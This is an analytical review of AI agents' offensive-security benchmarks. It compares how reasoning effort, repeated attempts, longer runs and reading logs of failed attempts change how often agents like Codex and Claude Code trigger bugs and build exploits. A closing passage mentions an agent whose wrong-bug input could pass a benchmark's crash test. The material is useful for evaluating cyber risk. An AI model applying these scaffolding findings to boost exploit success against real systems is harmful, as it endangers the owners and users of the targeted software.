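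Wijayadi and colleagues illustrate the difference with a task that involves an overflow bug in code for handling network address prefixes. With maximum reasoning, Codex found the overflow, confirmed that it corrupted memory and built a working exploit. Without reasoning, it fed large numbers of generated inputs to a different part of the program, stopped partway to install a memory-checking tool, and never reached the faulty code. It then submitted an input it had not validated. Better planning might have prevented this, but tool calls also timed out and used up part of the no-reasoning run, so Wijayadi and colleagues warn that the example doesn't separate the effect of reasoning from that of tool trouble.

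Raising reasoning effort to the maximum also made the average attempt last more than six times as long and cost 13 times as much. Wijayadi and colleagues report the cost and time for each setting but not the number of commands, so some of the gain may come from the agent taking more steps rather than reasoning more at each one.

Triggering a bug cost less than a quarter as much without reasoning as with maximum reasoning. For exploits, the test doesn't show which setting was more cost-effective. One maximum-reasoning attempt costs as much as 13 attempts without reasoning. If each attempt without reasoning had an independent 2.2% chance of success, 13 of them would produce an exploit 25% of the time, the same rate as maximum reasoning. An agent with that 2.2% chance would still fail all 20 tasks, with one attempt at each, about 64% of the time. The zero in the table is therefore compatible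 with attempts without reasoning matching maximum reasoning at equal cost, and also with them never producing an exploit.

### Effort and feedback when the task is only to trigger a bug

In *CyberGym*, the benchmark that CyberBinGym's tasks are derived from, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) ran four models with and without thinking on the same 300 tasks. The agent received the source code and a short description of the bug, and only had to write a proof of concept.

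| Model | Triggered without thinking | Triggered with thinking | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7.7% | 22.0% | 14.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 14.3% | 17.3% | 3.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.7% | 4.7% | 2.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.7% | 19.3% | 1.6 |

The GPT-5 comparison is between minimal and high reasoning effort, both limited to 100 steps. GPT-5's gain is therefore better evidence that deeper reasoning helps than the gain in CyberBinGym, where the longer runs could have included many more steps. The Claude models' small gains are weak evidence that reasoning doesn't help, because those models could use only 2,048 tokens for thinking. Claude Sonnet 4's 1.6-point gain amounts to five of 300 tasks, which could easily be chance.

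*SWE-Test* (2026) ran GLM-5.1 in Claude Code at three effort levels, with and without feedback on the inputs that the agent tried. Each combination had 60 trials, and success again meant triggering a bug.

| Reasoning effort | Success with feedback | Success without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 25.0% | 6.7% |
| Medium | 28.3% | 3.3% |
| High | 38.3% | 18.3% |

At low effort, feedback that let the agent test its guesses raised the number of successes from 4 to 15. Without feedback, raising effort to high increased successes from 4 to 11. Doing both raised them to 23, a gain about equal to the two separate gains combined. On these tasks, feedback therefore helped at least as much as higher effort. Higher effort mostly helped the agent construct the right input. With feedback, failures at that step fell from 32 at low effort to 23 at high effort, while failures to navigate to the bug barely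 changed, at 13 and 14.

Without feedback, the agent scored lower at medium effort than at low effort, though the difference was only two trials. *SWE-Test* recommends caution in interpreting its effort results. CyberBinGym tested only the two extremes of effort, so it can't show whether exploits increase steadily with effort or appear only near the maximum.

### One, two and three attempts

If an agent has a chance p of solving a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. Its chance of at least one success is

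Success@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

In the test of repeated attempts, Codex completed an exploit in 7 of 60 attempts, or 11.7%. If every task were equally hard, two attempts per task would produce an exploit on 22% of the tasks (1 − 0.883²), and three would produce one on 31%.

| Attempts per task | Triggered | Triggered, if all tasks were equally hard | Exploited | Exploited, if all tasks were equally hard | Total cost per task |
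|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.3% | 68.3% | 11.7% | 11.7% | $35.53 |
| 2 | 83.3% | 90.0% | 20.0% | 22.0% | $71.06 |
| 3 | 90.0% | 96.8% | 25.0% | 31.1% | $106.59 |

Repeated attempts more than doubled the share of tasks exploited, but the increase was smaller than the formula predicts, which suggests that Codex's failures clustered on particular tasks.

Codex's seven successful attempts covered five tasks. A task with only one success counts as solved in two of the three possible pairs of attempts, so the 20.0% figure is possible only if three tasks had one success each and two tasks had two. Codex did not exploit any task on all three attempts, and it never exploited the other 15. For triggers, the same calculation gives nine tasks triggered on all three attempts, five on two, four on one and two on none.

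For exploits, the gap between 25% and 31% is about one task in 20. If the seven successes had been spread at random among the 60 attempts, they would have fallen on five tasks or fewer about 12% of the time, so it is likely but not established that successes cluster on the same tasks. The evidence is stronger for triggers, where chance would produce results this uneven about 2% of the time.

The cost per newly exploited task rose with each attempt, from about $305 on the first to about $426 on the second and about $711 on the third.

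### Why clustering matters for brute force

Two invented sets of 20 tasks show how much clustering matters. In the even set, the agent has an 11.7% chance on every task. In the clustered set, it has a one-in-three chance on seven tasks and none on the other 13. The agent's average success rate on a single attempt is the same in both.

| Attempts per task | Codex's exploit rate | Even set | Clustered set | Cost per task |
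|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.7% | 11.7% | 11.7% | $36 |
| 2 | 20.0% | 22.0% | 19.4% | $71 |
| 3 | 25.0% | 31.1% | 24.6% | $107 |
| 10 | – | 71.1% | 34.4% | $355 |
| 30 | – | 97.6% | 35.0% | $1,066 |

The clustered set fits Codex's results better, although many other mixtures would fit them about as well. After three attempts, the success rates on the two sets differ by only six points. After 30, brute force solves nearly everything in the even set but has plateaued at 35% in the clustered one. An evaluator who applies the formula to the single-attempt rate could therefore greatly overestimate what an attacker with a large budget could do.

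Clustering matters most to an attacker who needs to break into one particular program. If that program is among the 13 hopeless ones, further attempts only waste money. An attacker who would accept any working exploit can spread attempts over many programs.

Tests with more attempts or more tasks also suggest that successes cluster on certain tasks. In Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4.5 triggered 28.9% of CyberGym's bugs in one attempt with a $2 limit, and 66.7% in 30 attempts without the limit, which cost about $45 per task. If each attempt had an independent 28.9% chance of triggering each bug, three attempts would have triggered 64% of the bugs and 30 would have triggered practically all of them. Removing the limit should have made each attempt stronger, so it can't explain the shortfall. The success rate more than doubled, which supports Anthropic's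 argument that many attempts better represent a motivated attacker, but most of the 30 attempts can't have added much.

*CyberGym* ran GPT-4.1 in four different agent scaffolds. Each scaffold triggered between 7.2% and 9.4% of the bugs, and together they triggered 18.4%. If their successes had been independent, the combined figure would have been about 29%. Using several scaffolds therefore triggered more bugs than using any one of them, but their successes overlapped more than they would have by chance.

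Claude Mythos Preview's failures in ExploitBench were also concentrated on particular bugs, and its complete exploits show this pattern more clearly. Lee and Brumley report that it fully exploited 18 of the 41 bugs at least once, and that it typically succeeded in two of its three attempts on those bugs.

A task that Codex never solved may still be solvable. CyberBinGym shares 41 tasks with ExploitGym, where agents also receive the source code and an input that triggers the bug. Agents captured the flag on 18 of these tasks in ExploitGym, but only on nine in CyberBinGym. Nine tasks that no agent solved in CyberBinGym were thus exploitable with more information, although some of those flags came through a different bug from the assigned one. The agents in CyberBinGym may have lacked information rather than attempts.

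### A coincidence between the two tests

With maximum reasoning, Codex triggered 18 of 20 bugs and exploited 5. It reached the same totals over three attempts per task, although a single attempt averaged only 13.7 triggers and 2.3 exploits. Wijayadi and colleagues describe the maximum-reasoning result as a single run, but they don't say whether it was one of the three recorded attempts or whether the two tests used the same 20 tasks.

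If the 18 and 5 are combined totals from three attempts, maximum reasoning was tried three times on each task and no reasoning may have been tried only once. Some of the apparent benefit of reasoning would then come from the extra attempts. The costs are evidence against this, because the maximum-reasoning run averaged $31.42 per task while the three attempts averaged $35.53 each.

If the run was one of the three recorded attempts, it was exceptionally good. The other two would have averaged 11.5 triggers and one exploit, and neither would have solved any task that this run missed. That would be very unlikely if the three attempts were otherwise alike.

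The match could also be a coincidence if the tests used different tasks or the maximum-reasoning run was a separate fourth attempt. Codex triggered 88% and exploited 20% in the main test, so 18 triggers and 5 exploits would be a normal result for a single run on typical CyberBinGym tasks.

The safest estimate of what reasoning adds therefore uses the single-attempt averages, assuming those attempts also used maximum effort, as their similar cost suggests. This reduces the gain in triggered bugs from 60 percentage points to 38, and the gain in exploits from 25 points to about 12. Reasoning still more than doubles the number of bugs triggered, but it adds complete exploits on only two or three tasks in 20.

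The same uncertainty affects another of the paper's findings. When Wijayadi and colleagues gave Codex only the vulnerable version of each program, it triggered 11 bugs and exploited 2. They compared this with the maximum-reasoning run, which triggered 18 and exploited 5, and that gap makes the patched version look very valuable. But compared with the single-attempt averages of 13.7 triggers and 2.3 exploits, having the patched version adds fewer than three triggers and almost no exploits.

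### An experiment that would separate effort from attempts

A better test would run one model at several effort levels on the same tasks, with the same budget per task at each level. At CyberBinGym's prices, about $315 per task would pay for ten attempts with maximum reasoning or 135 with none. Testing four effort levels on 20 tasks would then cost roughly $25,000. The tasks should be bugs that human experts have already exploited. Choosing tasks that a maximum-reasoning agent had solved would favour that setting, and including bugs that nobody can exploit would waste most of the money.

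The budget should apply to the total for each task, not to each attempt. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) compared effort settings from none to maximum on general tasks such as software engineering. It followed one benchmark's rule that any run costing more than $5 counts as a failure. A rule like that penalises high effort most, because its attempts cost the most. According to the same study, paired tests, which compare the settings task by task, detect differences more reliably than checking whether their error ranges overlap. An evaluator with only 20 tasks would need that extra sensitivity.

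The evaluator should also record how many steps each attempt takes, which would show whether high effort works through deeper thought or just longer runs. Recording the last exploit stage the agent reached would show whether low-effort attempts fail at different points or always at the same one. At every effort level, the evaluator should rerun attempts that failed because of tool faults, so that these faults aren't mistaken for a lack of reasoning.

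If the 135 cheap attempts exploit the same tasks as the ten expensive ones, reasoning effort is just one way to spend money on search, and an attacker could choose whichever setting is cheaper. If all the cheap attempts fail on a task that maximum reasoning exploits repeatedly, each one's chance of success on that task is probably below 2.2%, and the extra reasoning supplied a step that repeated attempts could not. The same test could produce both results, with cheap attempts triggering more bugs and expensive ones succeeding more often at the later stages.

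## Longer runs and runs that can see earlier failures

In the repeated attempts that Wijayadi and colleagues recorded, every run started from scratch, without access to earlier runs. An evaluator can also let a failing run continue for longer, or start a new run that can read the failed run's log. If persistence helps agents write exploits, comparing these designs should show whether the benefit comes from more time, restarting or learning from earlier failures.

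*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes a hacking agent as two nested loops. In the inner loop, the agent issues commands and stores the results in its memory for up to N rounds, so raising N allows longer runs. The outer loop restarts the agent up to k times, emptying its memory each time. The paper also describes a method in which the model reads its latest failed run and rewrites the instructions for the next one.

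Longer runs don't help an agent that is stuck on one approach and keeps issuing the same command. Restarting helps only if the runs differ from one another and the attacker can reset the target. An attacker can easily reset a private copy of a program, but not a live login page that locks accounts after several failures.

Wei and colleagues tested an openly released 2024 coding model on three sets of mixed hacking challenges. They raised the number of attempts (k) from 1 to 10 and the maximum rounds per attempt (N) from 10 to 30. Both changes raised the success rate, with diminishing returns. The model was far weaker than those of 2026, so the framework is more useful here than the scores.

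### Twenty-eight recent pwn challenges

The best evidence on pwn comes from Fujiwara and colleagues, who collected 28 challenges from 11 public competitions held between September 2025 and March 2026. They tested Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code and GPT-5.3 in Codex, with identical instructions. Both models' training data ended before the competitions began, so neither had probably seen the programs or their published solutions. The agent had to attack each program over a network from a separate container and retrieve a randomly generated flag. It had up to three attempts per challenge, each limited to 60 minutes.

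| Type of challenge | Challenges | Solved by Claude Code | Solved by Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programs, heap bugs | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| Ordinary programs, other bugs | 10 | 7 | 9 |
| Operating system kernel | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| JavaScript engine | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Escape from a virtual machine | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| All | 28 | 11 (39%) | 16 (57%) |

Heap bugs, which involve memory that a program requests while it runs, were much harder for both agents than other bugs in ordinary programs. The kernel results look surprisingly good next to ExploitGym, where Opus 4.6 exploited only one of 193 real kernel bugs. Fujiwara and colleagues point out that competition targets are smaller than production software.

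### Doubling the time limit

Fujiwara and colleagues then raised the time limit to 120 minutes on the challenges the agents had not solved. Claude Code's total solved rose from 11 to 16 and Codex's from 16 to 23. The hardest heap and kernel challenges remained unsolved.

These gains are 18 and 25 percentage points from a single doubling. On AISI's cyber tasks, a fivefold increase in the token budget let models solve about another 8% of the tasks, or three or four percentage points per doubling. The tasks were different, but each of Fujiwara and colleagues' agents also got another try at the challenges it had failed, an advantage unrelated to time.

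In the original results, Codex solved 16 of the 28 challenges in three attempts. If all the challenges had been equally hard for it, three more attempts of the same length would be expected to solve 57% of the remaining 12, or about seven. The longer runs solved seven. But the challenges clearly weren't equally hard, so the table also gives estimates that let difficulty vary by type of challenge.

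| New solves | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Expected from one more 60-minute attempt, difficulty varying by type | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| Expected from three more 60-minute attempts, difficulty varying by type | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Expected from three more 60-minute attempts, all challenges equally hard | 6.7 | 6.9 |
| Observed with 120 minutes | 5 | 7 |

Fujiwara and colleagues don't say how many attempts the agents had at the longer limit. If they had three, retries alone would have produced about as many new solves as Claude Code's five. Codex's seven are harder to explain that way, since retries would solve seven or more only about 4% of the time if difficulty varied only by type. Difficulty must also vary within each type, which would lower all the estimates. The extra hour therefore probably helped, more clearly for Codex than for Claude Code, but retries could account for a third or two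 thirds of the combined gain.

The time of each success would help separate the effect of the longer limit from that of retrying, but Fujiwara and colleagues report only the totals. A solve at minute 90 needed the longer limit, while one at minute 40 was just a successful retry.

Extra time can help only a run that is still making progress when the limit arrives. The Codex run that skipped the address leak was one, since it was still redesigning its exploit when time ran out. But *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026) found that the weaker agents mostly failed by writing programs that ran without triggering the bug or by stopping before they had used their budget.

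### Showing agents their own failed attempts

In a second experiment, on eight of the hardest challenges, Fujiwara and colleagues gave each agent the logs of its own failed attempts. The success rate per attempt, averaged over both agents, rose from 2% to 26%. The researchers report five new solves and credit them to "strategy correction".

Taken at face value, this effect is much larger than either more time or repetition could produce. An agent with a 2% chance on each attempt would solve a challenge within three fresh attempts 6% of the time. If reading the earlier logs raised its chance to 26% on the second and third attempts, it would solve the challenge 46% of the time.

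The 2% baseline is probably too low. Two agents making three attempts at each of eight challenges would make 48 attempts, and one success in 48 is 2%. But the challenges labelled hardest include some that the agents failed through bad luck. If all 28 had been equally hard, both agents would have failed about seven by chance alone, and new attempts without logs would have succeeded about 20% of the time. Some challenges really were harder than others, so the true success rate for retries without logs is likely between 2% and 20%. The experiment had no reruns without logs, so its results can't narrow that range.

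Codex had only five challenges left unsolved after the 120-minute runs, so it must have solved at least three of these eight without logs, either at first or with the longer limit. The five new solves may therefore overlap with the gains from the longer limit, so it would be wrong to add the two together.

Retrying alone probably doesn't explain the whole gain. When Wijayadi and colleagues gave Codex repeated attempts at a different set of tasks, it exploited about 9% of those it had failed once and about 6% of those it had failed twice. These tasks used real programs without source code, so the rates may be lower than on competition challenges, but they are far below 26%.

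### Why a log can help

The log of a failed attempt can show where the bug is, which input triggers it, how the program arranges its memory and which approaches didn't work. In Fujiwara and colleagues' study, agents found the bug in nearly every challenge, so even the logs of their failed attempts usually contained a good start.

A new run with a log also avoids two problems of a long run. It starts with an undamaged copy of the target, and the model's working context isn't yet full of old output. The second point may matter a lot. In a 2026 study of three agents on 24 reverse-engineering challenges, Nishizaka, Fujiwara and colleagues identified four weaknesses from the agents' failure logs. A fresh start could plausibly reduce two of them, "context limitation" and "plan persistence".

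Learning from logs combines persistence with planning. The agent searches by trying and failing, which gives it evidence it could not get by thinking, and then uses that evidence to plan a different route. An agent that could plan the whole exploit from the code would not need the failures, while one that only repeated itself would have the same chance of success on every attempt. The shared record in DoGNAVY-Exploit uses a similar idea.

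A log can also pass on a mistake. If the model misread the program's memory layout in the failed run and recorded the error as a fact, the next run may build on it. A run started without the log would not inherit the error.

Other evidence suggests that logs of a failed run help only when the agent understood enough of the problem during that run. *Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 88 reverse-engineering challenges, in which the agent has to work out what a compiled program does. Extra budget, persistence and reasoning effort each turned few of the failures into successes. The paper also compared four prompting strategies, including Reflexion, in which the agent reflects on its earlier attempts. The choice of strategy mattered much less than the choice of model, and its effect varied between models.

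In their hard cases, the agents recovered the program's structure but didn't understand its logic, so reading the log of such a run adds little. The pwn agents usually understood the bug and needed another way to exploit it. This could explain why the two results differ, although neither study tested it.

### One long run or ten short ones

Fujiwara and colleagues changed both the amount of compute and how the agents used it. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with several shorter ones that used the same total number of tokens. For this comparison, they rescored their existing long runs at smaller budgets instead of making new runs.

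Suppose there are n recorded runs of a task, and c of them succeeded within B/k tokens, where B is the total budget and k is the number of shorter runs. The estimated chance that at least one of k runs succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. McFadyen and colleagues had up to ten runs of each task.

For example, suppose four of a task's ten runs succeed within 10 million tokens, and one of those four succeeds within the first million. A single 10-million-token run then succeeds 40% of the time, but ten 1-million-token runs count as a certain success because one of the ten runs succeeded within a million tokens. If none had, the ten short runs would score zero.

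| Benchmark | One run | Ten shorter runs | Total tokens at which ten runs overtook one |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.501 | 0.784 | About 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.417 | 0.606 | About 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 0.657 | 0.720 | 5 to 10 million |
| FrontierMath | 0.625 | 0.653 | 9 to 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 0.673 | 0.701 | 23 to 30 million |

The scores are averages over six models at each benchmark's largest budget. Splitting the budget into short runs helped a lot on the two question-answering sets, where the model has no tools and can answer quickly. It helped much less on the other three benchmarks, and only once the total budget was large enough for each run to make real progress.

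The comparison left out AISI's cyber tasks. Of the five benchmarks, the closest to exploitation is TerminalBench, a set of automatically tested command-line tasks. As in a pwn challenge, the agent runs commands, sees the results and makes changes that persist. The 6.3-point gain on TerminalBench amounts to about five of its 86 tasks.

On all five benchmarks, newer models gained less from splitting. On TerminalBench, the newer model gained less in 13 of the 15 possible pairs (a rank correlation of −0.73 between release date and gain). Claude Opus 4.6, one of the newest, did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. Part of this trend is a ceiling effect, since a model that already solves most tasks in one run has little to gain from nine more.

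The scaffold's stopping rule probably favoured splitting. It ended a run when another model judged three or more consecutive submissions to be equivalent. Among the TerminalBench runs that received feedback on their submissions, about 60% of the failures ended this way, before the tokens ran out. The single long run was therefore often shorter than its 10-million-token limit, and a scaffold that pushed the agent to try something else might have made better use of the remaining tokens.

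### How far this carries over to exploitation

Splitting a token budget into shorter runs can help even when a model is still improving with more tokens. All six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, yet splitting the budget helped on average. But models solved some of AISI's cyber tasks only when their budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, and ten runs of 5 million would probably fail most of those. Exploits with many stages are likely to need a long run.

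Wang and colleagues' six-hour ExploitGym runs suggest that whether one long run is better than several short ones depends on the model. Opus 4.6 stalled early, so several short runs would have wasted less compute than one long one, though they might only have solved the same easy tasks again. For Claude Mythos Preview, short runs would have cut off the later successes. This fits McFadyen and colleagues' finding that newer models gain less from splitting compute across several runs.

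AISI could test this on its own hacking challenges without any new runs. It has five runs of each challenge for every model and knows how many tokens each success took, so it can compare one run with up to five shorter ones. If few of the 71 challenges involve memory corruption, we would still learn little about binary exploitation.

The method also can't show how much it helps to give a run the logs of earlier ones. The short runs in the calculation are the opening parts of independent long runs, so none could have learned from another. McFadyen and colleagues say they did not try mixtures of long and parallel runs, which would include restarting with a log.

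### The same tokens spent in three ways

A direct test would give each agent the same challenges and the same total budget under each design. With 30 million tokens per challenge, it could look like this:

| Design | Runs | Tokens per run | What a run knows about earlier failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| One long run | 1 | 30 million | Everything in its own history, summarised when the history grows too long |
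| Fresh restarts | Up to 3 | 10 million | Nothing |
| Restarts with logs | Up to 3 | 10 million | The logs of its earlier runs |

The tokens an agent uses to read logs should count against its budget, because a long log can use up much of a run. The evaluator should choose the challenges before seeing any results, which avoids the problem with the eight hardest ones. If the evaluator studies only challenges that agents have failed, all three designs should start from the same failed runs, and the fresh restarts would provide the missing baseline.

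If the long run beats the fresh restarts, the agents needed more time on a single attempt, and if the fresh restarts win, they were losing time to bad starts. Restarts with logs of earlier failures would have to beat both before an evaluator could credit the lessons in those logs. Further runs could test which lessons help by giving some agents only the verified facts from a failed run and others only the list of routes that had failed.

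Fujiwara and colleagues' 28 challenges would be enough to detect a large difference between designs. If one design solved every challenge another did plus five more, chance would produce a result that one-sided only about 3% of the time. Detecting smaller differences would take several repeats. Five repeats of all three designs would use at most 12.6 billion tokens per model, or about $12,600 at the price Heelan paid for Opus 4.5.

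## What agents do in failed and successful runs

A solve rate shows how often agents succeed, but not whether they planned their exploits or found them by trial and error. Logs are better evidence of this because they contain every command, its output and any reasoning the model wrote down. Several research teams have read logs to find out where runs went wrong and what successful agents did differently.

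### Stages that agents skip

Fujiwara and colleagues tested agents on 28 recent challenges. Two evaluators, each with at least five years of experience in binary exploitation, read the log of every failed run and noted the last stage the agent had completed. The table shows the number of challenges on which at least one of up to three runs reached each stage.

| Stage reached | Claude Code | Codex |
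|---|---|---|
| Found the bug | 27 | 26 |
| Triggered it | 26 | 26 |
| Leaked an address | 15 | 18 |
| Built a primitive | 12 | 19 |
| Captured the flag | 11 | 16 |

Leaking an address was the step that stopped both agents most often. Claude Code failed 17 challenges, 13 of them without leaking an address, and Codex failed 12, 10 of them without a leak. Once they had a leak, they usually solved the challenge. Claude Code solved 11 of 15 and Codex 16 of 18. Heap bugs caused much of the difficulty. Each agent triggered six of the seven, but Claude Code leaked an address on only one and Codex on three.

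An agent can reach a later stage without completing every earlier one. Codex built a primitive on 19 challenges and leaked an address on 18, so on at least one challenge it built a primitive without a leak. The counts don't record whether an agent skipped the leak or tried and failed to get one.

Fujiwara and colleagues describe two common patterns in the failed runs but don't say how many runs showed each. In one, the agent tries to go straight from the bug to running its own code. Codex did this on a challenge based on QuickJS, where it skipped the address leak. This was a planning error, since a plan that listed the stages would have included the leak.

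The other pattern is repeating an approach that an earlier step has already ruined. In one heap challenge, Claude Code's own trigger corrupted the program's memory records. Every later attempt to leak an address or build a primitive failed, and the agent never recognised the cause. Its original plan may have been sound, but it didn't check the state of memory after the first step.

Fujiwara and colleagues propose remedies for both patterns but did not test them. An agent could verify each stage before starting the next and inspect the memory records for damage. Agents solved more challenges in their experiments with longer limits and logs of failed attempts, so at least some of these failures were not fixed limits of the models.

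*Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* found a similar gap on Linux kernel bugs. When agents had no input that triggered the bug, Claude Code with Opus 4.6 still reached the bug in 7 of its 11 failed runs, and Codex with GPT-5.4 did so in 12 of 20. The paper also reports that successful agents rarely wrote a working exploit in one step. They worked on one stage at a time, testing their code, reading the crash or debugger output and revising, with a definite aim each time. Failures were more common when memory layout or timing hid the agent's progress, which fits the heap results above.

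### Many commands and no exploit

In Wijayadi and colleagues' main test, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, produced no successful exploits, although it made about 487 model calls per task, cost the most and took the longest.

| Agent | Model calls per task | Hours per task | Cost per task | Bugs triggered (of 100) | Exploits (of 100) | Stopped at a crash (of 22 exploitable tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
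| Codex, GPT-5.6 | 286 | 2.1 | $28.11 | 88 | 20 | 2 |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 116 | 1.3 | $14.90 | 85 | 6 | 13 |
| Kimi Code, Kimi K3 | 487 | 5.8 | $38.34 | 64 | 0 | 17 |

The last column covers the 22 tasks that at least one agent exploited, so their bugs were all usable. On most of these tasks, Kimi triggered a crash and got no further. It ran a debugger 8,432 times across the 100 tasks, compared with 4,509 times for Codex, but the extra testing didn't help when it was testing the wrong idea.

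In one failed run, Kimi spent 10.7 hours and $56.30 looking for a decompression bug in the wrong parts of the decoder and never triggered it. When Wijayadi and colleagues gave it a short description of the bug, it completed the exploit in 2.6 hours for $9.39. Descriptions didn't help reliably, though. Across 50 tasks, Kimi completed one more exploit with them and Codex completed two fewer.

Call counts are a rough measure of effort. One call can start a batch of tests, and in a 29-call Codex run that lasted half an hour, a single decompiling command took eight minutes. Hard tasks can also make runs both longer and more likely to fail, even if length itself doesn't cause failure. *Failure as a Process* (2026) cites a study of 9,374 coding-agent runs in which longer runs failed more often, but the relationship reversed once the researchers controlled for task difficulty. Difficulty can't explain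 Kimi's result, since all three agents had the same tasks, but it matters when comparing one agent's runs on different tasks.

Codex used an automated input mutation tool on 34 tasks. Such a tool makes many altered inputs and keeps those that reach new parts of the program. Codex exploited 6 of these 34 tasks (18%) and 14 of the other 66 (21%). This is only weak evidence that mutation hurts, because Codex would be expected to exploit about seven of the 34 if mutation made no difference.

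The tasks also differed. Codex chose when to use mutation, probably most often when a triggering input was hard to find. It studied the program first, then used mutation to look for an input that would trigger the bug. The exploit rate is also the wrong measure for this tool, which helps trigger a bug but not build a primitive. In a task based on Apache Arrow, a data-processing library, Codex used mutation to get its crash, then stopped mutating and studied the memory layout to build the rest of the exploit.

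Codex exploited 15 of the 18 tasks on which it used a tool to search for reusable pieces of program code. It usually did this search after it had gained control of the program, so using the tool was a sign that Codex was already close to finishing.

### Where 200 runs spent their tokens

In *Where Do the Tokens Go?*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2026) labelled what agents did in 200 runs on bugs from *CyberGym*. They tested four agent scaffolds on ten tasks, each with and without several cost-saving methods. The agents had the source code and knew where input entered the program. They succeeded if they produced a crash, so the runs cover only the early stages of exploitation.

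The agents spent 43.1% of the tokens finding and understanding the relevant code, and another 17.3% working out what would trigger a bug. These two activities were also the leading causes of failure. Lu and colleagues divided the blame for each of the 67 failed runs among the obstacles they found in its log, counting every run equally. Reasoning about triggers received 40.3% of the blame and understanding code 28.4%. Writing and submitting the input received less than 4%.

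Many failed runs also involved too little trial and error. In 38 of the 67 failed runs, Lu and colleagues found no sign that the agent ever tested a candidate input. Of these, 34 came from two older scaffolds, Cybench's and EnIGMA, both running DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The same model succeeded in all 50 of its runs in a third scaffold, OpenCode, so whether a model tests its ideas may depend on the scaffold. The older scaffolds cut off old history when it grows too long, which may have forced the agent to reread code it had already studied.

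Token shares don't reliably measure how much thinking the model did. A late step in a long run uses many tokens because it includes the agent's history, even if the model wrote only a line.

### Deciding that a bug is hopeless

Agents also fail by giving up early. Wang and colleagues counted model calls in ExploitGym and found that Claude Opus 4.7 gave up on bugs sooner than the older Opus 4.6.

| | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
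|---|---|---|
| Model calls per task, all tasks | 286 | 54 |
| Model calls per successful exploit | 102 | 102 |
| Flags captured by any route | 36 | 9 |
| Exploits through the assigned bug | 15 | 7 |

Successful exploits took both models about 102 calls on average, but Opus 4.7 typically stopped after about half that many. Opus 4.6 also captured 21 flags through bugs other than the assigned one, compared with two for Opus 4.7. An agent that judges the assigned bug hopeless can still search the program for a better one, but Opus 4.7 rarely ran long enough to do so.

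However, Opus 4.7 ran at a lower reasoning-effort setting than the other model, and some of its early stops may have been correct.

Kang, Gwon and Park (2026), in *Stopping Is Not the Limit*, tested the effect of making agents continue after they try to stop. They ran two openly released models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, on ExploitBench's V8 bugs with a limit of 2,000 turns. Without intervention, DeepSeek stopped before the limit in 96.7% of runs and MiMo in 92.7%. When the scaffold prompted them to keep working and summarised their history as it grew, DeepSeek's average rose from 3.1 to 4.9 of the 16 graded capabilities, and MiMo's from 3.0 to 5.4.

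Most of the benefit from extra turns came early. DeepSeek gained an average of 1.57 capabilities between turns 101 and 200, but only 0.04 between turns 501 and 600. By then, about 42% of its turns were attempts to stop, which used up the budget without running a command.

In 82.9% of DeepSeek's runs and 49.4% of MiMo's, at least one summary contained a claim that some capability was impossible. Some of these claims were wrong, since the same run later demonstrated the capability in 10.6% of the DeepSeek cases and 13.7% of the MiMo cases. Runs without such a claim achieved the same capabilities about twice as often. That comparison probably exaggerates the harm, because an agent that achieves a capability early has no reason to call it impossible.

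Kang and colleagues then changed the scaffold to restart the agent from a summary whenever its attempts to stop became frequent, and to record claims that something was impossible as unproven. They scored MiMo on the 21 bugs that Claude Mythos Preview had fully exploited, counting a capability if it appeared in any of three runs.

| MiMo-V2.6-Pro on 21 bugs | Share of capabilities demonstrated |
|---|---|
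| Stops when it chooses | 32.4% |
| Told to continue, with summaries | 53.3% |
| Told to continue, with restarts and "unproven" labels | 67.0% |

Persistence alone added about 21 points. Another 14 came from changing when the agent started afresh and how it interpreted its earlier failures, which is closer to better planning. MiMo-V2.6-Pro's score of 67.0% means it demonstrated an average of 10.7 of the 16 capabilities per bug. Only nine can be demonstrated without escaping V8's sandbox, so it must have escaped on at least some bugs. This weakens Lee and Brumley's inference that many more turns would not have helped weaker models escape, although MiMo-V2.6-Pro is newer than the models they tested.

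How readily agents give up varies widely between models and tasks. In the governments' joint testing exercise, Seah and colleagues found that one model gave up in about 40% of its failed hacking runs and the other in under 10%. Changing the prompt reduced the first model's rate only modestly. In *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), a test of finding and fixing bugs, some agents quit after a few failed hypotheses, often because the description of the bug was vague.

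### Dropping one route for another

The clearest signs of planning are runs in which the agent changed its approach for a good reason. In four of Codex's 20 successful runs in Wijayadi and colleagues' test, it rejected the patched bug as too weak to build an exploit on and exploited another. In one of these runs, it did so at turn 81, broadened its search, and at turn 101 found the bug it went on to exploit.

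In other comparisons, one agent dropped an unworkable hypothesis that another kept. In a PDF library, Kimi pursued a bug in font processing until it concluded that ordinary input never reached that code, while Codex found a different flaw and exploited it. In a network-switching program, Kimi concentrated on an input that made the program stop at an internal check. That input crashed only the unpatched version, so it could pass the benchmark's crash test even though it gave no control over memory. Being able to pass the test with the wrong bug may encourage an agent to keep pursuing that bug.

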